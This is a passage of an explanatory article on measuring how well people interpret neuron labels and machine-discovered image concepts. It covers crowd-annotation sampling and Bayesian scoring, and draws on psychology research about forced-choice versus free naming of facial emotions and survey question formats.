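ρ = average of [(a − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)] × [(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)]

where a is the neuron's activation for an image and c is the probability that the label applies to it. A computer can calculate a for every image, but c requires people.

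Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle" and a suggestion to look up unfamiliar terms. They didn't know which images activated the neuron, so they couldn't favour the label. They only had to recognise beetles, and software calculated how well their selections matched the activations. The word "contain" suits objects better than qualities, so the instruction would have been awkward for a label like "low quality photo", which helped people with some of Laina and colleagues' clusters.

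### Choosing the images that matter

Each judgment of one image cost 0.4 cents, so having three people check one label against all 50,000 images in the collection would have cost about $600, and the study had 1,000 labels.

A random sample is cheaper but likely to miss the concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 will contain none of them 91 percent of the time, and the correlation can't be estimated. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then gives each of them less weight. The weight is

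weight = (chance of drawing the image in a uniform sample) / (chance of drawing it in the actual sample)

Suppose a program picks out 1,000 images that probably matter, and the researchers sample 45 of these and 45 of the remaining 49,000. Each image in the small group is 25 times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample of 90, so it gets a weight of 0.04, while each image from the large group gets a weight of 1.96. If workers find beetles in 30 of the first 45 images and in none of the others, the estimated share of beetle images is 30 × 0.04 / 90 = 1.3 percent, compared with 33 percent without the weights.

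For the correlation, the ideal sample favours images with a large product of the two bracketed terms in the formula, mainly those that strongly activate the neuron and fit the label. The researchers didn't know in advance which images fit, so they estimated this with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They also gave every image at least a small chance of selection, so that images SigLIP had scored wrongly could still appear.

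This needed about one-thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach about the same accuracy, both in a simulation and with real workers. Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP, was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

### Combining answers that contain mistakes

A mistake on a heavily weighted image has a large effect on the estimate. In the beetle example, one wrong tick in the large group would add 1.96/90, or 2.2 percentage points, and more than double the estimated share.

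To find out how often workers made mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues had nine people judge each image for five neurons with clear labels such as "lizard". They compared the answers with ImageNet's labels and found an error rate of about 13 percent. Some of these apparent errors may come from gaps in ImageNet's labels, but workers would probably make more mistakes with less familiar concepts.

The usual remedies are to average the answers or take the majority. The researchers instead applied Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior, the probability that the image fits the label before anyone has looked at it. If two workers both tick the image, the updated probability is

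0.87² × prior / [0.87² × prior + 0.13² × (1 − prior)]

The table shows the result of each method for two workers:

| Method | Both tick | One ticks | Neither ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes, prior of 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Bayes, prior of 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

When a concept is rare, ticks from both workers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the many images without the concept give workers many chances to tick it by mistake. When the two workers disagree, their answers cancel out, leaving the prior probability unchanged.

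Oikarinen and colleagues tried a prior of 0.01 for every image and a prior that SigLIP estimated separately for each image. With SigLIP's estimates, they reached the same accuracy using about a fifth of the ratings. With the fixed prior, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, so most of the fivefold reduction comes from adding a model's estimates to the human ratings. Whenever two workers disagree, those estimates determine the result.

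Together with importance sampling, this cuts the cost about 150-fold (30 × 5). The researchers used 90 images and two workers per image, which cost 72 cents per label and $720 for the whole study. They estimate that conventional methods would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. Their test with real workers suggests that a correlation measured this way is typically off by about 12 percent of its value with SigLIP's prior and 16 percent with the uniform prior.

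### Which labels people confirmed

Five programs produced the 1,000 labels. Each labelled the same 200 neurons, 100 in a ResNet-50 (an older type of image network) and 100 in a vision transformer. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect picks the word whose CLIP similarity to the images best tracks the neuron's activations. INVERT chooses among the collection's own labels. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model summarise the images that most activate the neuron. MAIA is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses about the neuron.

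These are the average correlations, with the uniform prior and with SigLIP's:

| Program | ResNet, uniform | ResNet, SigLIP | Transformer, uniform | Transformer, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

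Linear Explanations scored highest in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. Labels from the programs that use language models are based mainly on the strongest responses and tend to be too specific, like "tabby cat" in the example above. Their quality also varied more from neuron to neuron.

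The size of Linear Explanations' lead is uncertain. The method used SigLIP to choose its labels, so the SigLIP prior may favour it. For the transformer, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.052 with that prior and 0.028 with the uniform one. The two methods' scores under the uniform prior have standard errors of 0.018 and 0.016, so the smaller lead could be due to chance. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since members of the team had developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect.

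The researchers also used SigLIP to choose which programs people would evaluate, selecting the five with the best automatic scores. They conclude that these scores are reliable because the order stayed stable when people did the judging. The order was stable for the transformer, but for ResNet, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place in the automatic ranking to second in the human one with the uniform prior, although the differences are small. People may have recognised things in its more detailed descriptions that SigLIP missed.

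All of the correlations are low. Workers' mistakes account for some of this, but many neurons also need more than one label, which people can't report when they are asked to judge only one. When the automatic test allowed a version of Linear Explanations to combine an average of 4.4 concepts for each ResNet neuron, its score rose from 0.179 to 0.292.

### Sparse features against human annotations

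Oikarinen and colleagues expect labels based on top images to work better for sparse features, because a sparse feature more often stands for one thing. Two papers from 2026 test sparse features on a large scale but collect very little new human judgment.

Chiaburu and colleagues scored up to 200 features per autoencoder using a language model's predictions rather than annotated concepts. They used their survey on the "branches" and "water" features to check these automatic scores. Across 14 of the survey's images, people's predictions tended to be better where the model's were better, with a correlation of 0.62. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87.

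The survey also covered only features that the model explained well. The model scored 0.66 for "branches" and 0.88 for "water", compared with an average of about 0.35 for the features of that autoencoder. The survey therefore didn't test whether people would also struggle with the features that the model explained badly. If people could interpret those features, a low automatic score would reflect a weakness of the software more than a property of the feature. The predictions also used five top images and five random ones, the compromise that had failed Oikarinen and colleagues' check. However, dividing each image into 16 patches does show where in a top image the feature doesn't respond.

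Klotz and colleagues relied entirely on existing annotations, made by people who recorded what an image contained and never saw a feature. For each annotated attribute, such as a striped belly, a program looks for the features that best predict it, using the score

F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images with the attribute + images that activate the feature)

The program can combine several features, because an autoencoder sometimes splits one concept among them. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. One feature responds to 60 of them and to nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Another responds to 30 of the other striped birds and to 10 birds without stripes, which gives 0.43. If a response from either feature counts, the pair finds 90 of the 100 striped birds with 10 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.90. The program keeps adding features until the score stops improving.

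A larger autoencoder has more features to choose from, so it finds better matches by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also test the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. If a plain belly becomes striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Larger autoencoders matched the annotations better, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably to these changes. A feature can therefore match an attribute well by responding to something that appears with it, such as the background.

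Rao and colleagues had tried a simpler comparison with 102 annotated attributes of scenes. For each image, they divided the number of attributes in both the predicted and annotated sets by the number in at least one of them. This overlap averaged 18.3 percent when their features predicted the attributes and 22.0 percent when CLIP matched images directly to the attributes.

In such comparisons, a feature can't earn credit for a concept that nobody annotated. Klotz and colleagues average their score over attributes, so a feature that matches none of them doesn't affect the result. The score measures how many of the annotated attributes the autoencoder has captured, not what share of its features people could understand. Chiaburu and colleagues found "branches" and "water" in the same collection of bird photographs that Klotz and colleagues used. Most people in the survey recognised both, but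 neither feature has a matching attribute because the collection's attributes describe the birds. "Water" might still earn some credit by coinciding with an attribute common among ducks, even though the feature doesn't represent that attribute.

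## Open and closed answers to the same faces: experiments on naming emotions

When De Santis and colleagues replaced BotCL's list with free naming, they also changed the images, the display and the participants, so we can't tell how much the list contributed. Psychologists who study facial expressions have come closer to isolating that effect, because they often varied how participants could answer while showing the same kind of photograph.

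Psychologists have argued about whether people everywhere see the same emotions in the same expressions. In the classic studies by Paul Ekman and others, participants looked at a posed face and picked one word from a short list of emotions. Researchers took high agreement across countries as evidence that the expressions are universal. The psychologist James Russell criticised this method in the 1990s. His main objection was to the list, according to a summary by Schiano, Ehrlich and colleagues (2000). He also objected that much of the data came from black-and-white photographs of a few trained actors, and that some experiments had too few trials or a poorly randomised order. In *Facial Expressions*, Ekman (1999) reviewed eight challenges to the evidence and the answers to them.

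### When the better word is missing

Russell's simplest demonstration, published in 1993, used an expression of anger from a standard set of slides. Depending on the list of words they were given, a majority of participants chose "contempt", "disgust" or "frustration" for the face. When the list included both "anger" and "frustration", an average of only 12.5 percent chose "anger".

If "anger" is the right answer, most people missed it even though it was on the list. If "contempt", "disgust" and "frustration" are wrong, most people given the other lists chose a wrong answer. Either way, a majority for a word only means that people found it the closest of the words offered.

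The same thing can happen with a cluster. Suppose 20 people look at group 14, the crops of bird heads, and 14 of them would call it "beak" if they could, while six would call it "head". The researchers' list decides what they report:

| List | Answers | Modal share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, wing, tail | 20 "head" | 100% | 1.00 |
| head, beak, wing, tail | 14 "beak", 6 "head" | 70% | 0.56 |

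In this example, the better list produces lower agreement. A researcher who compared only the agreement scores would choose the worse list and report that everyone sees a head, even though most people had noticed the beak.

### "None of these terms are correct"

One remedy is to let people reject the whole list. Frank and Stennett did this in *The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions* (2001) by adding the option "none of these terms are correct". Agreement on the standard expressions stayed above chance, and the agreement on incorrect labels disappeared. Participants chose the none option when they saw an expression outside the standard set. Adding four more emotion words to the list did not change the pattern of agreement from the earlier studies.

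This is good evidence against the claim that the list alone creates the agreement. If people picked the least bad word every time, they would have done so for the novel expression too.

It is a weaker answer to how much a list inflates agreement, because scoring above chance is easy. With six emotions and a none option, random choice would pick any given answer 14 percent of the time. A participant who sees only that a face looks unpleasant can rule out "happiness" and "surprise" and guess among "anger", "disgust", "fear" and "sadness", which gives a 25 percent chance of being right without recognizing the particular emotion.

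The result for the four extra words can be reconciled with Russell's finding that participants mostly stopped choosing "anger" once "frustration" was available. An extra word takes answers away from the intended one only if it describes the face about as well. "Frustration" is close in meaning to "anger", but many other emotion words aren't close to anything on the usual list. Lengthening a list is therefore a fair test only if the new entries include the words that people would have used themselves.

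The wording of the none option matters too. People can choose "None of these terms are correct" because they clearly see an unlisted emotion, such as frustration, or because they see no emotion at all. BotCL's "None of them" was ambiguous in the same way.

### Choosing by elimination

A list can also lead people to choose a label they don't associate with the picture. DiGirolamo and Russell called this the process of elimination hypothesis in *The emotion seen in a face can be a methodological artifact* (2017). Participants match words to the faces they recognise, then give the leftover word to the face they don't recognise.

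Russell had tested the idea in five experiments with 120 children aged two to ten. The children saw an array of faces that included a made-up, meaningless expression, and had to pick the person who felt a certain emotion. They picked the meaningless face for "fear", for "jealousy" and for invented emotions called "pax" and "tolen". After only two such trials, they also used the new word when they were free to call the expression whatever they liked.

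That last result is a problem for any study that uses both formats with the same people. A free answer is normally taken as evidence that a participant found the word unaided, but these children had picked it up from a task a few minutes before. In a study of discovered concepts, participants who had just chosen "crown" from a list of bird parts could easily write "crown" for the next cluster.

Asking for free names before the choice avoids this problem, and one experiment suggests that the naming doesn't in turn influence the choice. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, some participants freely named faces before a task in which they chose the face that matched an emotion. Naming the scowling, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces did not help them choose those faces later, at least in trials where the wrong face was equally pleasant or unpleasant and equally calm or excited. Those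 trials are equivalent to Laina and colleagues' hard negatives, since participants can't solve them by noticing that one face looks unhappier than the other.

Agreement scores, even those that correct for chance, can't detect when people choose a label by elimination. Suppose ten people label four clusters using the list "wheel", "sand", "sky" and "fur". Three clusters obviously match the first three words, and the fourth is a random mixture. If everyone expects each word to fit one cluster, all ten will call the mixture "fur". Pairwise agreement is 1 for every cluster. Krippendorff's alpha is also 1, because it penalises words that people use for everything, and each person uses "fur" only once.

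A none option helps only if the researchers report how often people chose it. If all ten people answer "none" for the mixture and the researchers count this as a fifth label, alpha is still 1, but the none rate for that cluster goes from 0 to 100 percent.

Another defence is to add labels that fit none of the faces. With four extra labels, participants have five unused words for the mixture instead of one, and two people guessing among them will agree only 20 percent of the time. Frank and Stennett's four additional emotion words are therefore more important than they may seem. If elimination had produced most of the agreement on the standard expressions, the extra words should have reduced it, as long as they were believable candidates.

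*The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* instead makes elimination harder by using plausible wrong options, some closer to the right answer than others. If someone is cackling with amusement and the options are "amusement", "anger", "sadness" and "boredom", participants hardly need to look at the face. For a cluster of wheels, a similar test would offer "hubcap", "tyre" and "round object" instead of "sky" and "grass".

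It is less clear how often adults choose labels by elimination. Contempt is a good test case because many people are unsure what the word means and could choose it just because they have ruled out the other labels. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) point out that participants in 15 studies consistently judged one version of the expression as contempt. In their own first experiment, they found that elimination did not explain why people chose the word from a fixed list. Researchers therefore need to test for elimination with each label rather than assume it whenever people choose from a fixed list.

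### The same faces without a list

Agreement usually falls when people have to find the word themselves. According to Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019), participants from remote cultures agree more often than chance when they choose from a list, but studies using free labels for the same photographs consistently fail to find this. Guessing doesn't explain the difference, since agreement in the Hadza study was still lower for free labels after scores were corrected with the formula used earlier for the intruder tests.

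*Recognition of Emotions From Facial Point-Light Displays* allows a closer look at the drop. In the experiment, 37 people saw faces reduced to moving points of light and gave both open and multiple-choice answers. The table compares their scores with those expected if everyone who had named the emotion correctly chose it again from the list and everyone else guessed. The calculation assumes that the list contained only the four emotions.

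| Emotion | Open answer | From the list | Expected, guessing among four | Expected, guessing between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 93.2% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Happiness | 90.5% | 97.2% | 93% | 95% |
| Anger | 56.8% | 75.7% | 68% | 78% |
| Disgust | 37.8% | 81% | 53% | 69% |

Having people pick an emotion from a list instead of naming it freely makes little difference for happiness and surprise, but it more than doubles the score for disgust. Blind guessing explains only about a third of that increase.

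Elimination would explain more of it. People who are sure about happiness and surprise can cross out those two words and guess between "anger" and "disgust", which is the assumption in the last column. This roughly matches the result for anger but falls 12 points short for disgust. Perhaps seeing the word "disgust" reminded some people of an emotion they had half recognised.

The scoring of the open answers could also explain some of the gap. If a participant writes "repelled" or "grossed out" and the researchers accept only "disgust", the answer counts as an error in the first column, although the same person would have chosen correctly from the list. "Annoyed" for an angry face is harder to score. Accepting it brings the open score closer to the closed one, but by that standard Russell's "frustration" would arguably be correct too, and his 12.5 percent would become a majority. Coders of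 free labels thus have to settle the same question that Ghorbani and colleagues faced with "person" and "face".

*The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* compares forced choice with open answers and concludes that the worry about the format is unfounded. Its 33 participants recognised between 68 percent (fear) and 94 percent (happiness) of the expressions. But they saw validated photographs, which are usually chosen by asking people to select, rate or state the emotion in each face and keeping the faces on which they agree. A list should matter least for such photographs, just as it mattered least for happiness and surprise in the dot experiment.

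The format even affects tasks that require no naming. Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren't As Universal As Scientists Have Thought* describes an experiment in which Maria Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues asked Americans and members of the Himba, an ethnic group in Namibia, to sort photographs of faces. People sorted the faces into six piles when they had emotion words to guide them, and more loosely when they didn't. So if the instructions in a study of discovered concepts mention possible labels, participants may use one of them to find an intruder.

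*A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) suggests that participants who agree on an emotion may be answering "how would people label this face?" rather than judging what the person feels. People also report emotions in neutral faces and letters of the alphabet, and they agree on these about as much as on real expressions. High agreement can therefore come from a shared habit of labelling, which a longer list or a "none" option would not prevent.

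### How rarely two people choose the same word

People can understand a thing and still choose different words for it, so low agreement in free answers doesn't necessarily mean they are confused. In the 1980s, George Furnas, Thomas Landauer and colleagues studied the words people choose for familiar things, to learn which ones a computer system should accept as commands or search terms. For *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), they collected spontaneous names in five areas and were surprised at how much the names varied. The things people named in the group's research included recipes for main courses. Patrick Durusau, who writes about search and indexing, quotes a finding from the group's 1983 paper that two people picked at random used the same word for a thing only 10 to 20 percent of the time.

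This is a pairwise agreement of 0.10 to 0.20 for exact words. It also limits the modal share. If a share m of people use the most common word, then two people will both use it with probability m², so m² can't exceed the pairwise agreement:

m ≤ √0.20 = 0.45

With a pairwise agreement of 0.10, the limit is 0.32, so no single word would have worked for even half of the people. In another passage that Durusau quotes, Furnas and colleagues recommend storing many alternative words for each thing, which they found made people's attempts three to five times as successful. If one word works 15 percent of the time, storing many would work 45 to 75 percent of the time.

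Merging synonyms when scoring agreement lets different words for the same thing count as a match, just as accepting alternative words does in a search system. A pairwise agreement of 0.15 for a cluster is therefore not evidence that people can't interpret it, unless the researchers have merged synonyms or know how well people agree on something familiar in the same task.

The benchmark for agreement depends on what people are naming, and they agree more on objects with an everyday name than on recipes. For the photograph that 53 percent called "cake" and 19 percent called "food", two people chosen at random would have given the same name at least 32 percent of the time (0.53² + 0.19²). A study of discovered concepts could include a few hand-made clusters of cakes or chairs, collect free names for them in the same questionnaire, and use the agreement on those names as a realistic maximum.

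### Open and closed questions in opinion surveys

Survey researchers have compared the two formats on a larger scale, with questions that involve no pictures. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, ran several experiments on national samples in the United States. Some compared open with closed questions, and others varied whether respondents were offered a "no opinion" option.

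Besides the totals for each answer, they checked whether the form of a question affected how answers related to education. Choosing an open or closed question could change that relationship, so a researcher might draw a different conclusion about educated and less educated people depending on the format. Offering a "no opinion" answer mainly changed the totals and had a more limited effect on the relationship with education.

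With images, a list could similarly hide differences between groups of participants. Suppose ten birdwatchers and ten other people look at a cluster of pale stripes above birds' eyes. When asked to name it in their own words, the birdwatchers write "supercilium" and the others write "head". Given BotCL's list, which has no entry for the stripe, all 20 might choose "head", and the researchers would conclude that experts and non-experts see the same thing. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues drew this conclusion from answers to a list of 13 parts. The conclusion may be true, but using a list made them more likely to reach it.

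In a later book quoted by Rosenfeld Media, Schuman and Presser found no strong support for the view that open questions are better, but warned that "total elimination of open questions from survey research would be a serious mistake". They recommended systematically comparing open and closed versions when developing a new question. Drawing on the book, Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) similarly recommends starting with open questions, testing a lot, and offering "don't know" if the aim is to collect informed opinions.

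For opinions, there is often no way to tell which format is closer to the truth. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, distinguish opinion questions from factual ones, for which each person has a true answer that one could in theory check. Emotions in faces fall between the two, since researchers usually treat the emotion the actor was posing as correct, but Russell disputed this. When two formats produce different names for a discovered concept, such as "beak" and "head", researchers can test which name better predicts the response to new images instead of choosing the more common one.

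### What should carry over to discovered concepts

The effects of the list itself should carry over almost unchanged from faces to clusters. People will choose the nearest available word for a cluster, as they do for a face, and they will be as tempted to give a leftover label to a set of brown smudges as to an unfamiliar expression. The order of the tasks should also matter, though adults who have seen many clusters may pick up words less readily than young children did after two trials.

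Frank and Stennett's reassuring results are less certain to apply to machine-discovered concepts. Their participants had seen faces all their lives and knew the usual emotion words, so they could tell when an unfamiliar expression fitted none of them. A participant seeing a cluster of photographs for the first time has no familiar categories to compare it with, and almost any group of photographs shares some feature found in a list of parts, colours and backgrounds. BotCL's participants chose a label for random highlights on bird photographs in 21 percent of their answers, even though they could choose "none".

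The gap between open and closed answers may well be larger for clusters than for most faces. The list barely improved people's scores for happiness, which has a common name that comes to mind at once. Clusters of wheels or dogs are similar. A cluster of plumage with flecks that shrink towards one edge is more like disgust in the dot experiment, or worse, because participants have no single word to recall. If a list included a long label for such a cluster, people could go from almost total disagreement to almost total agreement without seeing anything different.

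Labelling habits probably matter less for unfamiliar clusters, since nobody has learned what people usually call them. These habits matter again when the display shows a recognisable object, such as a whole bird.

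## Comparing none rates and agreement across studies

The psychologists could isolate the effect of a list because they kept the faces the same. Studies of discovered concepts differ in the display, the question and the scoring all at once:

| Study | Display | Answer | None option | Control | Agreement measure | Concepts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 60 cut-outs | Free theme | Not described | Three planted images | Not reported | 1,376 per network | 3 per unit |
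| Gale and colleagues | 100 generated images | Free name after a "yes" | "No" | Output units with known labels | Agreement on the name, generous matching | 3,299 | 5 or 6 per unit |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Segments with photographs | One word | None | Random segments, not named separately | Modal share, synonyms merged | 15 | 30 |
| Laina and colleagues | Ten random images | Choice of two images | None | ImageNet classes | Krippendorff's alpha | 140 | 3 per task |
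| Schwettmann and colleagues | Image before and after a change | One or two sentences | Not mentioned | Random directions | BLEU, BERTScore | 600 per method | 10 descriptions each |
| Wang and colleagues | Top images with heat maps | Fixed list | "None of them" | Annotated and random concepts | Pairwise agreement, "None" discounted | 28 | 20 or 30 per concept |
| Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues | 16 highlighted images | List of 13 parts | Not mentioned | None | Votes for the top labels | 12 | 24 |
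| Rao and colleagues | 12 top images and a word | Ratings from 1 to 5 | For the word only | CLIP's own neurons | Average rating only | 15 | 22 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Top images | One or two words | "no pattern" | Another model's concepts | Embedding similarity | Not stated | 72 |

Only two studies, by Gale and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, report both a none rate and a score for agreement on names. Gale and colleagues found a none rate of 78 percent for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and Wang and colleagues found 13 percent for BotCL's bird concepts, but the two rates don't measure the same thing. Gale and colleagues' participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, whereas the list in the BotCL study offered ten colours. A participant who noticed only that everything was black would therefore count towards the none rate in the first study but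 not in the second.

### Ten answers and four agreement scores

The scoring can matter as much as the question. Suppose ten people describe group 14, the crops of bird heads. Three write "beak", and one each writes "bill", "head", "face", "bird head" and "yellow". The other two write "no pattern". Ten people form 45 pairs, and the share of matching pairs depends on four decisions that researchers make after or before collecting the answers:

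| Scoring | Answers | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical words only | 3 "beak", all others different | 3 of 45 | 7% |
| Synonyms merged | 4 "beak", 3 "head", 1 "yellow", 2 refusals | 9 of 45 | 20% |
| List with "None", refusals left out | 4 "beak", 3 "head" | 9 of 21 | 43% |
| List without "None" | 5 "beak", 4 "head", 1 "wing" | 16 of 45 | 36% |

In the first row, only the three people who wrote "beak" match each other. The two "no pattern" answers don't count as a match here because neither person named anything. Counting them would give 4 matching pairs out of 45, or 9 percent.

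The second row treats "bill" as "beak", and "face" and "bird head" as "head". The four "beak" answers form six pairs and the three "head" answers form three. A more generous coder could count a beak as part of a head and merge all seven answers, which would give 21 pairs and 47 percent agreement.

For the third row, the same people choose from "beak", "head", "wing" and "None". The person who would have written "yellow" finds no colour on the list and picks "None", so the none rate rises from 20 to 30 percent. The researchers then calculate agreement only among the seven people who named something. Nine pairs still match, but the score more than doubles because the total number of pairs has dropped from 45 to 21.

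In the last row, the list has no "None", so the three people who would have chosen it have to guess. If each picks a different one of the three labels, one joins the "beak" group, one joins the "head" group and one is the only person to pick "wing". This adds seven matching pairs, all of which include someone who guessed. Agreement would instead be 53 percent if all three picked "beak", and 27 percent if all three picked "wing".

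The highest score in the table is about six times the lowest, although all ten people see the same thing in every row. A published agreement score is therefore hard to use without the none rate and the matching rule. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of people who gave each answer, so readers can apply the rule they prefer.

### Lists of different lengths

The list of three in the last row has higher raw agreement (36 percent) than merged free names (20 percent), but people who pick at random from three labels will match a third of the time. With the adjustment for guessing used for the intruder tests, the list of three scores (0.356 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.03, barely above chance. Free names have a much lower chance level because people can write anything. If two answers about different concepts match 3 percent of the time, free names score (0.20 − 0.03) / 0.97 = 0.18, which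 is higher than the score for the list of three.

The same 36 percent on a list of twelve labels would be more impressive. Random choice would produce a match only one time in twelve, so the corrected score would be 0.30. Scores on Wang and colleagues' 24 digit combinations and Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues' 13 animal parts need this correction before they can be compared.

Counting the labels is a crude way to estimate chance, though. If researchers added nine irrelevant labels, such as "wheel" and "sofa", to a list of bird parts, nobody would choose them and the answers would stay the same, but the assumed chance level would fall and the corrected score would rise. Krippendorff's alpha avoids this problem because it estimates chance from the labels people used across all concepts. If half of all answers in the questionnaire were "beak", 40 percent "head" and 10 percent "wing", two random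 answers would match 42 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²). An agreement of 36 percent would then be below chance, however many unused labels the list contained.

None rates need a similar comparison because a longer list usually lowers them. Adding "yellow" to the example list would reduce the none rate from 30 to 20 percent without making the concept clearer. A longer list also makes it easier to find a label for a meaningless display, and a random control like BotCL's would reveal this effect.

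### Four reasons to answer "none"

People may choose "none" because the images share no pattern, the right label is missing, they see a pattern that has no name, or they didn't look properly.

*FaCT* (2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable each of 46 collections of images was as a single concept. The instructions included an example of a simple concept that is easy to see but hard to name, which participants were told to count as interpretable. Another example seemed to show the colour black, but it counted as uninterpretable because the highlighting covered only part of the black area. In a naming test, participants could easily have answered "no pattern" to the first and "black" to the second, the opposite of the intended ratings.

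The same instructions told participants that each concept needed only a few seconds of attention. This is reasonable with 46 collections, but a pattern that takes a minute to notice will get a low rating from someone who spends five seconds on it. Whether participants report "no pattern" therefore depends partly on how long the researchers ask them to look.

A few extra questions can separate the four reasons:

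| Reason | Extra question or control | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | Choose another image from the group | Near chance, although the person does well on obvious groups |
| Missing label | "What would you have called it?" | A word that helps other people find the images |
| Pattern without a name | Choose another image from the group | Mostly correct, but no usable word |
| Low effort | Obvious groups, such as chairs, mixed in | "None" for these too |

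Suppose 60 people answer "none" and then choose between two new images, and 42 of them (70 percent) choose correctly. Since guessing gives 50 percent, about 24 of the 60 could probably tell which image belonged. If 15 of those 24 also write a usable word, the list was missing a label for them, and the other nine saw something they couldn't name. The wrong image should come from a similar group, as in Laina and colleagues' harder test.

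Everyone should get the extra questions, including those who chose a label. If only "none" leads to more work, participants will soon learn to avoid it.

Obvious groups are a fair test of effort only if researchers allow for ordinary mistakes. If attentive people make errors at the 13 percent rate that Oikarinen and colleagues found, excluding anyone who fails at least one of three checks would remove 34 percent of them. Excluding only people who fail two or more would remove 5 percent.

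A fifth cause of "none" answers is a display that people can't read, such as one with BotCL's faint highlights. Researchers could detect this by asking participants whether they could make out the highlighted area.

### People and concepts are both samples

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a method, not just about the few concepts in their questionnaire. Those concepts are then a sample from all the concepts that the method finds, just as the participants are a sample of people. Both samples add uncertainty to an average such as the naming rate, the share of answers that name something:

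variance of the average ≈ (variance between concepts) / C + (variance between people) / P + (remaining variance) / N

C is the number of concepts, P the number of people and N the number of answers. Adding people reduces the second and third terms but not the first.

Suppose a method has an average naming rate of 70 percent. Single concepts typically differ from this average by 25 percentage points, because some are much clearer than others. People differ by 10 points, because some are more cautious. This gives the following standard errors, the typical distance between a study's result and the true average:

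| Concepts | People | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 7.9 points |
| 30 | 60 | 600 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 60 | 600 | 3.2 points |

Testing ten times as many concepts cuts the error in the estimate by more than half, while recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces it. The additional concepts don't add work for participants, since each person still answers ten questions.

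BotCL's digit concepts show the same effect with real data. Wang and colleagues tested all eight active concepts, so their results for that network have no error from sampling concepts. But training BotCL again could produce eight different concepts. The discovery rates of the eight tested had a standard deviation of 0.288, so their mean has a standard error of 0.288/√8 = 0.102 as an estimate for BotCL in general. With unlimited participants per concept instead of 20, the standard error would still be about 0.100.

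The number of people needed per concept depends on the claim. Six answers per concept are enough to estimate an average over a method's concepts, because six answers form 15 pairs and the noise averages out over 100 concepts. They are far too few to support a claim about one concept, such as "people see group 14 as a beak".

The concepts also have to be a random sample, or one that researchers can reweight. Laina and colleagues tested equal numbers of clusters from seven bands of purity. For SeLa, the average coherence over the bands is 94 percent. If half of all SeLa's clusters were in the lowest band and the rest were spread evenly over the other six, the average over all clusters would be 85 percent.

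Results from hand-picked concepts can't be reweighted to represent the full set. If 30 of 100 concepts make sense and the researchers test only ten of those 30, free names, lists and intruder tests will all give excellent results, and none will show that the other 70 concepts don't make sense.

### Problems that both formats share

Some errors affect free names and lists equally. Suppose a unit responds to branches, and all ten images in the display show a bird on a branch. Most people will look at the bird and write "bird" if they answer freely, or choose "bird" if it is on the list, so the two formats will agree on the wrong answer. This error is more likely when the display uses top-activating images. Only new images, such as a branch without a bird, would expose it.

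Participants may also lack the knowledge to see what the images share. De Santis and colleagues trained LCBM on close-up photographs of skin lesions as well as on everyday images. Its concepts matched 14 kinds of lesion with an average F1 score of 0.58, close to the 0.60 for photographs of 100 everyday classes. But the user study drew its images from the concept dictionaries printed in the paper, which include no skin photographs. Shown the lesion concepts, most of the 72 participants would presumably have written "mole" or "spot" for many of them. Dermatologists might have agreed on more specific names, or found that the concepts mixed harmless lesions with dangerous ones.

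There is little evidence about abstract concepts either. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) notes that research on concept-based explanations of image classifiers usually deals with concrete categories and their visual features, so what we know about people's understanding is limited to these cases. Its contrasting example is a photograph of children playing football next to railway tracks, which a model classifies as dangerous although no single object in it is the danger. If a discovered concept grouped such scenes, some participants might write "children", others "railway" and others "danger", and only the last group would have named what the scenes have in common.

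### Names that don't help people predict the model

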